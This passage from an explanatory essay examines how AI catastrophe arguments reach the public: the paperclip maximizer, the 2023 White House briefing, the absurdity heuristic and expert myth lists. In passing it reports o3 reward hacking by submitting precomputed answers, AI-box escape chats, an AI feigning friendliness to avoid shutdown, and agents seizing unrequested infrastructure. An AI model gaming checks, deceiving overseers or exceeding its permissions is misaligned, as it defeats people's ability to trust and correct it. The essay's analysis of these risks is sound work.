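| What went wrong? | The AI took an order too literally | They designed its goals badly | Training left it with a different goal |
| Would a better-worded order have helped? | Yes | Perhaps | No |

Researchers call it outer misalignment when an AI's makers set the wrong goal, and inner misalignment when the AI ends up with a different goal from the one they set.

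On 27 October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter about the popular reading. In the exchange that followed, he called it "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and said that its lesson was "false and not valuable". The forum post *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* shows that this confused even people who took his warnings seriously. Its writer described starting to "question my own sanity", because similar examples appear in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in Rob Miles's videos on AI safety (where the AI collects stamps) and on the popular blog Wait But Why. One commenter wondered why somebody trying to save the world would let almost everyone misunderstand his metaphor for a decade, then correct them in an unclear tweet.

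Yudkowsky had in fact corrected it at least once before, on Harris's podcast in 2018, when he said that the idea had been "a little bit distorted" into a story about a factory. But this was 15 years after his message to the Extropians, and the rest of the complaint is fair. It is also hard to blame the public for the distortion, because in the paper people usually cite, Bostrom blames the disaster on a mistake by programmers and ends the passage by telling us to be careful what we wish for. The popular version adds a factory owner to what Bostrom wrote and leaves out something that only Yudkowsky had in mind.

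He also goes too far in calling the popular lesson false. Designers do sometimes ask for the wrong thing, as they did with the agent that put a bucket over its head. TDWI adds the case of a simulated robot that was supposed to move forward as fast as possible and evolved to be very tall and fall over. A commenter on the forum post worded the lesson more usefully, saying that if an AI is going to do exactly what we say, we have to be "insanely precise".

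### "Nobody would build it"

One commenter on *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* argued that nobody will ever train an AI to maximise paperclips, so it doesn't matter what such an AI would do. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody will. On the podcast he said that the people at Google are "not dumb enough" to tell an AI to make paperclips, and that such plots come from Hollywood, where the writers need somebody to be stupid. The objection therefore defeats only the popular version of the scenario, because in Yudkowsky's version the AI's makers get paperclips without asking for them.

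The objection is harder to answer when it concerns safeguards. Another commenter pointed out that a paperclip maximizer lacks the goals of never harming anyone, obeying people and shutting down when told to. Its makers have in effect left out the off switch, which a sensible company wouldn't do whatever it wanted the AI to produce. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had similarly told Harris that if the AI made too many paperclips, he would unplug it or shoot it.

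Yudkowsky replied that Tyson should imagine being the one in the box, and cleverer than the person holding the gun. Tyson would then try to seem friendly rather than make threats, since people give more resources and freedom to a machine they trust. Yudkowsky had tried something similar by playing the AI in two online chats with people who were sure they would never let it out. He staked 10 dollars on the first and 20 on the second, and both people let him out. This is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because he has kept the conversations secret and two volunteers from one mailing list are a tiny sample.

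Developers would have to train an AI to accept being switched off, using the same kind of training that, on Yudkowsky's account, fails to instil the goals they want. This is a real difficulty, but a willingness to be switched off may be easier to instil than a full set of human values, and developers can at least start testing for it while their systems are too weak to do much harm.

### "It would know what we meant"

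The psychologist Steven Pinker made a well-known case against the story in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and he returned to the subject in 2026 in an exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander. In the book he argues that such scenarios are self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also require an AI that can work out how to rewire brains but not what its instructions meant. Pinker considers choosing sensibly between conflicting goals to be part of intelligence.

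Pinker is right about the popular version of the paperclip maximizer, because a machine that could conquer the world would know that the factory owner didn't want to be killed. In his paper, Bostrom suggests asking a superintelligence to help us work out the real intention behind a request, which assumes that it could work this out.

Yudkowsky's AI knows what people want and pursues something else, so its behavior doesn't come from misunderstanding them. Refusing to call such a machine intelligent wouldn't change what it does. If we see one building a Dyson sphere, Yudkowsky says, we can withdraw the word "intelligent", but "it's still over there building Dyson spheres".

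*varieties of doom*, a LessWrong post, disputes Bostrom's 2014 book, arguing that AIs "will in fact probably understand what we mean". When AIs come to understand us may matter more than whether they do. If it happens while people still control their training, developers can use that understanding, for example by having one AI judge whether another's plans fit what people intended. This makes premise 2 of the catastrophe argument less likely, though it doesn't rule it out.

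### What today's systems do with instructions

Language models don't look much like the machine in either version. If we ask one for ten paperclip designs, it gives ten and stops. It makes reasonable guesses about what we meant, and it has no single goal that anyone can identify.

Yudkowsky answers that the number of goals makes no difference. An AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would be as bad for us as one that wanted only paperclips. He used one goal because it is easier to explain. This is a fair answer if none of the AI's goals includes our welfare, but Christiano doubts that assumption.

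In June 2025 METR published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which describes how OpenAI's model o3 cheated in tests to get high scores. In one case, when told to write a faster program, it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out and submitted that instead. It cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in less than 1 per cent at a larger set of other tasks. METR thought one reason for the difference might be that the model could see how the first set was scored. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of cheating was what the user wanted, it said no every time.

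o3 gave Pinker's critics a very clear example of a machine that understands an intention and ignores it. But it isn't a good example of Yudkowsky's story, because its goal wasn't arbitrary. Training had rewarded high scores, and the model pursued a high score. Much more capable systems have since replaced o3, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also went far beyond their instructions during a test. So far, AI systems that depart from what people want have behaved more like students cheating on an exam than like a genie or a paperclip maximizer.

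### Did the joke help?

The paperclip maximizer has spread widely. Although the Riemann story had the advantage of appearing in the field's standard textbook, the paperclips inspired a popular online game. TDWI claims that the paperclip maximizer has shaped AI safety research more than almost any other idea, but doesn't explain how anyone could measure that. Bostrom's book must also have helped spread the idea, so the choice of paperclips doesn't fully explain its popularity.

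Chen, Arun and TDWI also preserve the argument's point that the AI doesn't act out of malice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects even to calling a paperclip maximizer a psychopath, since nobody would call a nuclear weapon one. A goal as bland as making paperclips makes it easier to believe that a machine could cause a disaster without hatred. In all three retellings, however, somebody gives the AI its goal, and none explains that training might produce a goal nobody chose.

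The joke also seems to have done harm. TDWI reports that some people dismiss the story as science fiction. A commenter on the forum post worried that people who rightly reject a literal paperclip machine will also reject the whole danger, because this is the example everybody knows. Yudkowsky noticed that people doubt different parts of the story. Those who admire intelligence can't see why such a clever machine would make paperclips, while those who think of computers as mindless accept that but can't believe a machine could become so powerful.

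All of this evidence is anecdotal. A proper test would tell some people the paperclip story and others the same story about a medicine, then compare how many understood it and how many took it seriously. Until then, the most plausible answer is that the paperclip made the story easier to understand but harder to take seriously, and that the factory owner did more than the paperclip to discredit it. The owner makes it a story about a foolish order, to which "Who would order that?" is a good reply, but that reply doesn't address the possibility of training going wrong.

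The example was also meant for a different audience. Yudkowsky was arguing with someone who trusted any superior mind to create something worthwhile, and a paperclip maximizer is a very good counterexample to that view. Most people have never held the view, so they hear the example without knowing what it was meant to refute.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers now say "squiggle maximizer", after the tiny molecular shapes, so that nobody will think of a factory. Others complain that this is a different idea and should not replace the old one. The new name may also deter outsiders. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, by an alignment researcher who puts the chance of doom at about 5 per cent, cites the economist Robin Hanson's observation that small groups with unusual beliefs develop their own language. Sceptical outsiders usually don't bother to learn it, so they attack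 the belief in general terms without reaching the arguments behind it.

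## Laughter at the White House in March 2023

Yudkowsky has also warned the public without mentioning paperclips. On 29 March 2023, he wrote in TIME magazine that if somebody builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The next day, a reporter read those words aloud at a White House press briefing, and people laughed.

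### What happened in the briefing room

The exchange took place on Thursday, 30 March. Asher (2023), *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, in the Independent, and Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* both wrongly put it on a Friday, which would be 31 March. The transcripts at The American Presidency Project, an online archive, and in Roll Call's *Press Briefing* (2023) are both dated 30 March. Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, confirmed that date during the briefing when she mentioned that the Transgender Day of Visibility, which falls on 31 March, was the next day.

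The briefing had covered a school shooting and an American reporter detained in Russia. Then someone asked about baseball, calling it "not a life-or-death question", and Jean-Pierre laughed and agreed. Peter Doocy of Fox News spoke next, saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people thought AI posed profound risks to society and humanity, and asking whether the White House would regulate it. The transcript records no laughter at this question. Jean-Pierre pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, which she said dealt with safety, civil rights and civil liberties.

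Doocy then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had warned that without an indefinite pause on AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" People laughed, including Jean-Pierre, who said Doocy's delivery was "quite something". Doocy asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She replied that the White House had seen the letter and understood the concerns. He asked whether Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware. She said the administration was taking it very seriously, but that Doocy had put it in a very dramatic way. He asked what could be more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying. After more laughter, she thanked him "for the drama" and moved on. She had used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times and never said whether she thought the warning was true.

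It isn't clear what people were laughing at. In the archive's transcript, the first laugh comes after Doocy's understatement, so they may have been laughing at his joke. Mediaite's version has one laugh after the prediction and another after the joke. Nobody laughed when Doocy asked about "profound risks" a minute earlier, but the two questions are hard to compare because the earlier one had a thousand experts behind it instead of one and didn't include a joke.

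We can therefore infer little from the laughter about what the White House thought of the catastrophe argument. Jean-Pierre made fun of Doocy's delivery and gave no reason to doubt any of the argument's premises. His question was reasonable, but she didn't answer it.

### What Yudkowsky had written

Doocy quoted the six words correctly but put the condition in his own words. Asher's article puts both parts in quotation marks, as if Yudkowsky had written the whole sentence. The paraphrase fairly reflects Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite halt, but it leaves out that the deaths depend on somebody building an AI much smarter than people. Anyone who heard only Doocy's version could think the chatbots of 2023 were about to kill everyone.

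It also leaves out the reasons. Yudkowsky wrote that developers could in principle make an AI care about us, but that nobody yet knows how. He thought we would do about as well against an AI that didn't care as a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish. It wouldn't need an army, because it could email DNA sequences to laboratories that already make proteins to order, then use the proteins to build artificial life. He thought making such an AI safe could easily take 30 years of research, and that if people got it wrong the first time, they wouldn't be alive to try again.

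Most of this supports premises 2 and 4. The article gives little reason to expect a superintelligence, so even a reporter who read it all aloud would not have given the full argument. Yudkowsky was also far more confident than most researchers, and called everyone's death "the obvious thing that would happen".

Doocy didn't mention the most startling part of the article, Yudkowsky's proposals for governments. Yudkowsky wanted them to halt large training runs everywhere, including military ones, and to track every specialised AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wanted governments to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers accused him of calling for violence, or even for nuclear first strikes. In notes dated 30 and 31 March, he replied that he meant lawful force by states, and that the nuclear risk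 he had in mind was retaliation by the other country. A question about the airstrikes would have tested the White House's position better than one about self-awareness.

According to Yudkowsky's article, the danger does not depend on whether AI is conscious. He spent three paragraphs on consciousness, but as a separate moral worry, that we might create beings with rights and treat them as property. Doocy's question made self-awareness sound like part of the threat. Press coverage went further. Yudkowsky's article doesn't mention robots, but Asher's article describes the subject as "robots", and Mediaite's refers to "self-aware machines" and a "robot apocalypse".

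### The letter and the statement

Jean-Pierre added to the confusion by referring to "the letter" in her answer, because Yudkowsky's warning wasn't in a letter. Asher then wrote that the letter came from Yudkowsky's institute, but it came from the Future of Life Institute. Yudkowsky had refused to sign it because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

The letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to the letter, companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody could understand or reliably control. People who wanted a six-month pause so that safety work could catch up now had to answer for the views of a man who expected everyone to die.

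Two months later, on 30 May, the one-sentence statement about extinction appeared, signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing it, also names Hinton, fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the head of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed too, but none from Meta did.

The sentence is 22 words long and specifies no probability, date, mechanism or policy. People who put the risk at 1 per cent and at 50 per cent could both sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in its preamble that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement should make this easier by showing how many experts share them. The preamble gives no reason for the difficulty, but fear of ridicule is a likely one. Yudkowsky had written in March that more researchers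 dared to predict a catastrophe in private than in public.

Signatures from the people who run the leading companies make a warning harder to call crazy, but they also invite suspicion about the signers' motives. In the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times also asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

### Why the sentence sounds absurd

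Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) had already proposed an explanation for this kind of reaction. It starts from the representativeness heuristic, our habit of judging how likely something is by how typical it looks, which psychologists have demonstrated in many experiments. Yudkowsky suggests that this habit has a mirror image, the absurdity heuristic, which makes us judge a claim false because it sounds bizarre. Eggs that unscramble themselves would trigger it, and so would machines that think. He cites no experiment on the absurdity heuristic and introduces it with the words "if there is" one, so it remains a hypothesis.

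He also guesses that we react more strongly when an absurd claim comes with a plan or a request. We may just shrug if a man says he saw a little blue man in the street, but we are less patient if he says the little blue man will bring us a pot of gold in return for our wallet. If this guess is right, Yudkowsky made his warning harder to accept, because his TIME article also made large demands.

People may also have laughed because they find it hard to fear something they have never seen happen. Some psychologists think that we avoid thoughts of death, and joking is one way to do that. Nobody has tested any of these explanations on the people in the briefing room.

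The absurdity heuristic is usually right, since most objects don't fall upwards. Yudkowsky lists three situations in which it misleads us:

- We know the law behind the strange result. If we can calculate that a helium balloon will rise, we should trust the calculation.
- We have good evidence for something that sounds wrong. His example is research finding that extra spending on medicine does nothing for health, which people reject because they know that medicine cures.
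- We are looking so far ahead that our sense of what is normal no longer applies. He thinks this happens with most forecasts that look fifty years ahead.

He doesn't conclude that anything can happen. As far as we know, nothing in the 20th century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. (One commenter objected that nuclear reactions would have broken the 1850 version, which doesn't count mass as energy.)

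Yudkowsky's boldest claim is that over the last few centuries, people who cried "Absurd!" would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know". Another commenter doubted this, because we remember the absurd ideas that came true and forget the many that didn't. Somebody else cited the astronomer Carl Sagan, who said that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers but also at Bozo the Clown, so being laughed at doesn't mean someone is right.

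A further comment explains how both sides could be partly right. Suppose ten claims sound absurd and one of them comes true. We can score a forecaster by multiplying the probabilities he gave to what happened in each of the ten cases. A higher score is better.

| Chance he gives each claim | His score |
|---|---|
| 50% ("I don't know") | 0.1% |
| 10% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One in a million | 0.0001% |

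In this example, a forecaster who gives every absurd claim a 1 per cent chance does about nine times better than one who says "I don't know", so Yudkowsky's claim is wrong. But a forecaster who gives them one chance in a million does about a thousand times worse, because being nearly certain and wrong lowers a forecaster's score sharply. Nobody knows how many absurd-sounding claims about technology come true, and if only one in a million does, the most dismissive forecaster is right.

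### The asteroid precedent

People once laughed at astronomers for a similar warning. Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's work on near-Earth asteroids and comets, remembered "the giggle factor" of the early 1990s in an interview quoted in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013). When somebody said these objects could be dangerous, people would laugh and ask when the last time was. The answer was 1908, when one about 300 feet across apparently exploded over central Russia.

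In July 1994, 21 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter while many of the world's astronomers watched. The largest struck with a force of six million megatons, according to Scientific American's *The Comet That Battered Jupiter, and Shook Congress*. That is about 240 times the explosive power of all the world's nuclear weapons at their peak. NASA's *How Historic Jupiter Comet Impact Led to Planetary Defense* (2019) describes the impact as a wake-up call. In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and it had done so by the end of 2010.

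The warning didn't gain support as quickly as this suggests. A year after the impact, the Los Angeles Times' *Impact on Jupiter Has Few Reverberations* reported that the search for asteroids had shrunk by about half. Astronomers had hoped for about five million dollars a year, but federal funding had fallen below one million. Tom Gehrels, who searched for asteroids with a 74-year-old telescope in Arizona, had laid off two of his crew of eight. He warned that if an asteroid arrived before anyone had time to deflect it, "All the people will die." By 1998 scientists had spent several more years lobbying Congress, and Hollywood had made two films about impacts, so the comet wasn't the only reason support had grown.

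When astronomers did look, they found no large asteroid that seemed likely to hit the Earth in the coming centuries. The people who giggled were right that no such impact was coming soon, but they were wrong to think the danger wasn't worth checking.

The asteroid warning also had advantages that the AI warning lacks. Astronomers could point to craters and the extinction of the dinosaurs, so the main question was how often impacts happen. There is no known case of an AI wiping out its makers. Astronomers were also asking for a few million dollars, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to shut down much of an industry and risk a war. It makes sense to want stronger evidence before taking much more drastic action.

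A reader commenting on a copy of the TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, compared the clip of the briefing to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which politicians and television hosts won't take an approaching comet seriously. The comparison assumes that Yudkowsky is right. The film's astronomers have calculated the comet's path, and nobody has done anything comparable for AI.

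### The apocalypses that didn't come

Many other warnings about the end of civilisation have not come true. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists nuclear war, pollution, resource exhaustion, overpopulation and global warming, along with the current fear that AI will "disassemble humanity for parts". The essay concludes that the demand for technological apocalypses is much greater than the supply.

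The essay traces these fears to the First World War. In the 19th century some intellectuals worried that industry would run out of coal, but the public took little notice. After 1918 writers across the West predicted that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. In Olaf Stapledon's 1930 novel *Last and First Men*, poison gas wipes out Europe's population. Palladium argues that the spread of such ideas has little to do with how plausible they are, though it accepts that we should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

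This record is a good reason to be suspicious when a new apocalypse becomes fashionable, because people evidently find such predictions convincing even when they are wrong. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be around to add it to the list. This doesn't apply to the failed predictions of mass starvation or the collapse of society, since survivors could have recorded those disasters.

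The list also mixes unconditional forecasts with conditional ones. People warned that a full nuclear war would destroy civilisation, and there hasn't been one. Yudkowsky's warning is about what will happen if someone builds a superintelligence, and nobody has, so our survival doesn't refute it. Some warnings may have helped to prevent what they predicted. The fears of the 1920s led to a treaty limiting warships, though it didn't stop the Second World War. The people who had predicted the bombing of cities were right that it would come, but it didn't end civilisation as they had expected.

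### When strangeness should lower belief

If all we know about a claim is that it sounds bizarre, we should doubt it. Jean-Pierre's audience heard six alarming words without the argument behind them, so they had no reason to believe that everyone would die. We should doubt a claim even more if it contradicts a well-tested law, as claims of perpetual motion do, but none of the four premises contradicts such a law.

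Once somebody has given reasons for a conclusion, the quality of those reasons matters much more than how strange the conclusion sounds. In Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander gives the example of a man who hears about evolution, decides that monkeys can't turn into humans, and refuses to think further about it. The man might have been right to doubt the idea when he first heard it, but he was wrong to stop there. Similarly, somebody who has read the catastrophe argument and still finds it ridiculous should be able to say which premise is wrong, as Klainerman, Narayanan and Kapoor do.

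Strangeness is also a better reason to doubt Yudkowsky's confidence than to reject his argument. Nobody has experience predicting what a superintelligence would do, so it is hard to see how he can call our deaths obvious, and anyone who is sure that we would survive should be less confident for the same reason.

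## Experts' lists of myths about AI risk

Researchers who worry about AI have often listed the public's most common mistakes about their argument in order to correct them. One of the fullest lists is *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* by the Future of Life Institute, which later published the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. The list is undated, but its poll of experts comes from a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. The institute wanted to clear up misunderstandings so that people could argue about questions that experts actually disagree on, such as whether to build autonomous weapons.

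### The myths and their corrections

The institute says the danger comes from AI's competence, though many people think the worry is that AI will turn evil. Its example is that humans don't generally hate ants, but would destroy an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. This is still an accurate account of the catastrophe argument in 2026, but the comparison has the same weakness as the one with chimpanzees, because ants had no influence over what humans became.

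Even careful writers still describe dangerous AI as malicious. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Scott Alexander explains that we couldn't simply switch off a "truly malicious" AI, because it would hide its malice. An AI without malice would also have reason to hide its plans, to avoid being switched off.

On consciousness, the institute gives the example of a driverless car. If one hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car feels anything. This correction is also right. But some people raise consciousness as an argument against the risk. The philosopher John Searle argued that computers can't be conscious and so can't be motivated to destroy us. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), treats that as an open debate.

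A closely related belief is that machines can't have goals. The institute replies that this thought wouldn't comfort you much if a heat-seeking missile were chasing you. The example shows that a machine can act towards a goal without wanting anything, but it doesn't show that machines will seek power, because a missile has only the goal its makers gave it and never tries to stop anyone disarming it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are a better example for a reader in 2026, because they tried to get internet infrastructure that nobody had asked them to get.

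People also imagine that the danger comes from robots. According to the institute, a misaligned superintelligence would need only an internet connection, since it could make money online and pay or manipulate people to do the physical work. The Hugging Face attack, which agents carried out entirely over a network, supports this. Armed robots could still be dangerous for reasons outside the catastrophe argument, which is why the institute counts autonomous weapons among the real controversies.

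When Stuart Russell told the Puerto Rico conference that many people think only Luddites worry about AI, the audience laughed. The case against that belief has become stronger since then, because Hinton, Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies have signed the statement on extinction. The institute also argued that funding safety research needn't be controversial, since a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. That comparison was fair while researchers were asking for modest funding, but it fits less well with the pause the institute called for in 2023, which would require a much larger sacrifice.

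The institute calls it a myth that we can be certain human-level AI will arrive soon, or certain that it won't. In 1956 the founders of the field expected ten men to make a significant advance towards thinking machines in one summer. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The median guess among researchers at the Puerto Rico conference was that human-level AI would arrive by 2045, but some guessed hundreds of years. Experts still disagree this widely, so the institute is still right that the date is uncertain.

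One of the institute's corrections is now wrong. The institute lists as a myth that people who worry about AI think it is only a few years away, and says that most of them expect it to take at least decades. By 2026, many of the most prominent people who worry, including some who run AI companies, expected it within years, though plenty of other experts still gave later dates.

### The robot in the picture

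The institute says AI researchers roll their eyes at headlines such as "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind". These articles usually show an evil-looking robot with a weapon, and the institute is tired of such "metal monsters with red shiny eyes". It says the articles combine three misconceptions, about evil, consciousness and robots. It also sympathises with roboticists such as Rodney Brooks, who feel the tabloids have demonised them. One expert Baum quotes thinks people on all sides of the debate are annoyed with journalists who illustrate every article with the Terminator.

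Articles correcting these myths often carry the same pictures. In October 2019 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* under a photograph of a robot hand holding a human skull. Pictures further down show the hand pressing a button and making a peace sign. Editors usually choose the pictures, so this may not have been Russell's idea. He did instigate *Slaughterbots*, a popular 2017 video against autonomous weapons, but that video is about machines built as weapons.

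Picture editors struggle to illustrate AI risk because a misaligned program in a data centre looks the same as a well-behaved one. Baum suggests that pictures of the Terminator do harm by making the subject look like science fiction. He argues that most people think of technology as a tool that humans control, and are glad of a reason to dismiss anything that threatens this view. That is plausible, but he cites no experiment on the pictures' effect.

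### Other explanations and their comparisons

In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014), Luke Muehlhauser, then running MIRI, corrected only two misconceptions. The first was that an AI would suddenly "wake up" and want to kill us. The second was that the argument for AI risk assumes AI is coming soon or improving exponentially. He and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted work on safety to start early because they thought it would take several decades.

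Muehlhauser admitted that correcting these mistakes doesn't prove that AI is a serious threat. The technical problems might look easier after more research, or governments might act together as they did to protect the ozone layer. In the survey he cited, AI scientists gave an "existential catastrophe" an average probability of 8 per cent. But his reassurance about dates is now a reason to worry, because we have started too late if the safety work takes decades and the AI takes only years.

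Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) answers a sceptic's questions. The sceptic argues that humanity may be dangerous to lions, but lions would kill one unarmed person, so a single AI might be just as helpless. Alexander replies that the AI would have our whole civilisation to work with. His example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who became a multibillionaire after posting a design on an internet forum. This shows that someone can get very rich online without meeting anybody, but it is weaker evidence that an AI could take control, because people adopted Bitcoin voluntarily.

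Alexander also takes seriously a joke by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Suppose Mars has room for 10 billion people, and 100 settlers double in number every 20 years. The planet is three-quarters full after about 523 years and full only eight years later. (Alexander gives 458 and 464 years, but this arithmetical slip doesn't affect his point.) Settlers who waited for the problem to become obvious would have almost no time to solve it. The analogy works only if growth is exponential, which Muehlhauser says the argument for AI risk doesn't need to assume. It also leaves open what the first hundred settlers could usefully do.

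The FAQ shows how quickly such explanations go out of date. In 2016 Alexander wrote that no AI could pass a first-grade reading test. An editor later added that GPT-4 did better than 89 per cent of people on university and law exams, and GPT-4 is now old too. Much of the FAQ also describes a machine that takes instructions too literally and has no common sense. One commenter explained that the early warnings assumed developers would train AI purely by reward, without first letting it learn language. Another reader asked why nobody had written a replacement and whether the case was too weak, and was told that there were plenty of explanations.

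Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* starts with systems people already know, such as social media algorithms that maximise clicks because that is what their makers asked for, and argues that future systems will have the same fault. His imaginary superintelligence is a household robot called Robbie that does the shopping for a woman called Harriet. In his review, Alexander says that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was "unabashedly a weird book", whereas he could imagine his mother nodding along to Russell's.

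Alexander saw a drawback in this respectability. Russell gets readers to agree that AI is dangerous by listing harms such as deepfakes and job losses, but Alexander thought the evidence for several of them was poor. A hasty reader would miss Russell's qualifications. Alexander's complaint about the evidence was easier to make in January 2020 than it is now, especially for deepfakes.

Russell's remedy, the theme of his 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. If Harriet lunges for the off switch, Robbie the robot takes this as evidence that it is doing something she dislikes, and lets her press it. The hard part is deciding which possibilities Robbie should consider. In one of Russell's examples, a robot learns that somebody values paperclips at 80 cents, when she actually values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12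 cents on weekdays. The robot can't discover this pattern if it never considers it, but it can't learn anything general if it considers every possible pattern. Russell admits that nobody has a working system that solves this.

Stuart Russell has kept looking for ways to explain the danger. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021), the first of his four BBC Reith Lectures discussed whether fears of AI are well founded. TIME has retold his story of an alien civilisation that emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and gets an out-of-office reply. Like the other comparisons below, the story makes one point well but stops working if we extend it.

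| Comparison | Point | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| We control tigers (Future of Life Institute) or lions (Alexander) although they are stronger | Intelligence brings control | People did this together, over thousands of years |
| Governments solved the ozone problem (Muehlhauser) | The world may act in time | Scientists could measure the damage, and industry had substitutes |
| We would prepare now for an asteroid due in 2069 (Russell) | A distant danger can need early work | Astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path |
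| Nuclear engineers who want to control a reaction aren't Luddites (Russell) | Warning about a technology isn't opposing it | Some people who warn about AI do want to stop it |
| Aliens announce their arrival (Russell) | We are ignoring something we expect | The aliens will come whatever we do, but AI comes only if we build it |

### A list with superintelligence on it

The website AI Myths includes the warning itself, *Superintelligence is coming soon*, in its list of myths. The entry argues that all existing AI is narrow, like a pocket calculator. It says that a system built for one task is typically useless for any other, and can fail after even a small change to the rules. The site relies heavily on the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that all intelligence is specialised and that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably fail at being an octopus.

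The claim about narrow AI has aged worse than anything else in the institute's list. Even GPT-4 could write programs, compose poetry and pass law exams without a separate system for each. Chollet's argument about obstacles has held up better. He says that a lack of intelligence isn't what stops us from solving problems such as inequality, and that very clever people don't have correspondingly great control over the world. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case against premise 4. This argument is a good reply to the comparison with lions, but it is weaker against an AI that can copy itself thousands of times, which no person can do.

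AI Myths concedes that nobody can definitively refute speculation about superintelligence, but adds that nobody can rule out an alien overlord on its way to destroy us either. The two cases differ because companies are spending billions of dollars on building advanced AI. By 2017 Baum had counted 45 projects that aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects.

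The institute also calls it a myth that we *know* superintelligence will arrive this century. But it treats the uncertainty as a reason to start safety research, whereas AI Myths argues that speculation about superintelligence draws attention away from the AI we have.

### What 111 experts thought

Experts disagree about AI risk, which makes it harder to say which list is right. Field (2025) tried to find out why they disagree in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16 per cent worked in industry. Only 9 per cent, or about ten people, were AI safety researchers.

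Field reports in his summary that 78 per cent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77 per cent in the main text). But 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate these risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Somebody can consistently think a danger exaggerated and still want researchers to work on it. Forty-two per cent thought AGI too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35 per cent thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

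In Field's survey, 21 per cent of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence, the hypothesis behind premise 3, well or fairly well. About 16 per cent knew a little about it, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field writes that only 21 per cent had heard of the idea, but the true share is at least 37 per cent. It is still remarkable that so many specialists barely knew one of the argument's main ideas.

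Field found that the people who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in how far people thought the risks were overstated. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. These researchers know the terms and worry about the risks, so a few of them could produce much of the pattern.

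The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could even argue the opposite, that their fear may come from unfamiliarity with how AI systems work. But neither this inference nor the original one is reliable.

Field also gave each expert one of four texts to read. One was by Russell, two were other warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. The experts' concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to show that the reading had caused it. They found Russell's text the most convincing.

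He then asked them to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One named the belief that AI will eventually "behave in a way that will destroy humans". Another took nearly the opposite view, that the biggest risk was people ruling out a catastrophe as impossible. Others named the belief that we can turn AI off, the idea of conscious machines from the movies, and the failure to see that the real villains are corporations.

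### Who can call something a myth?

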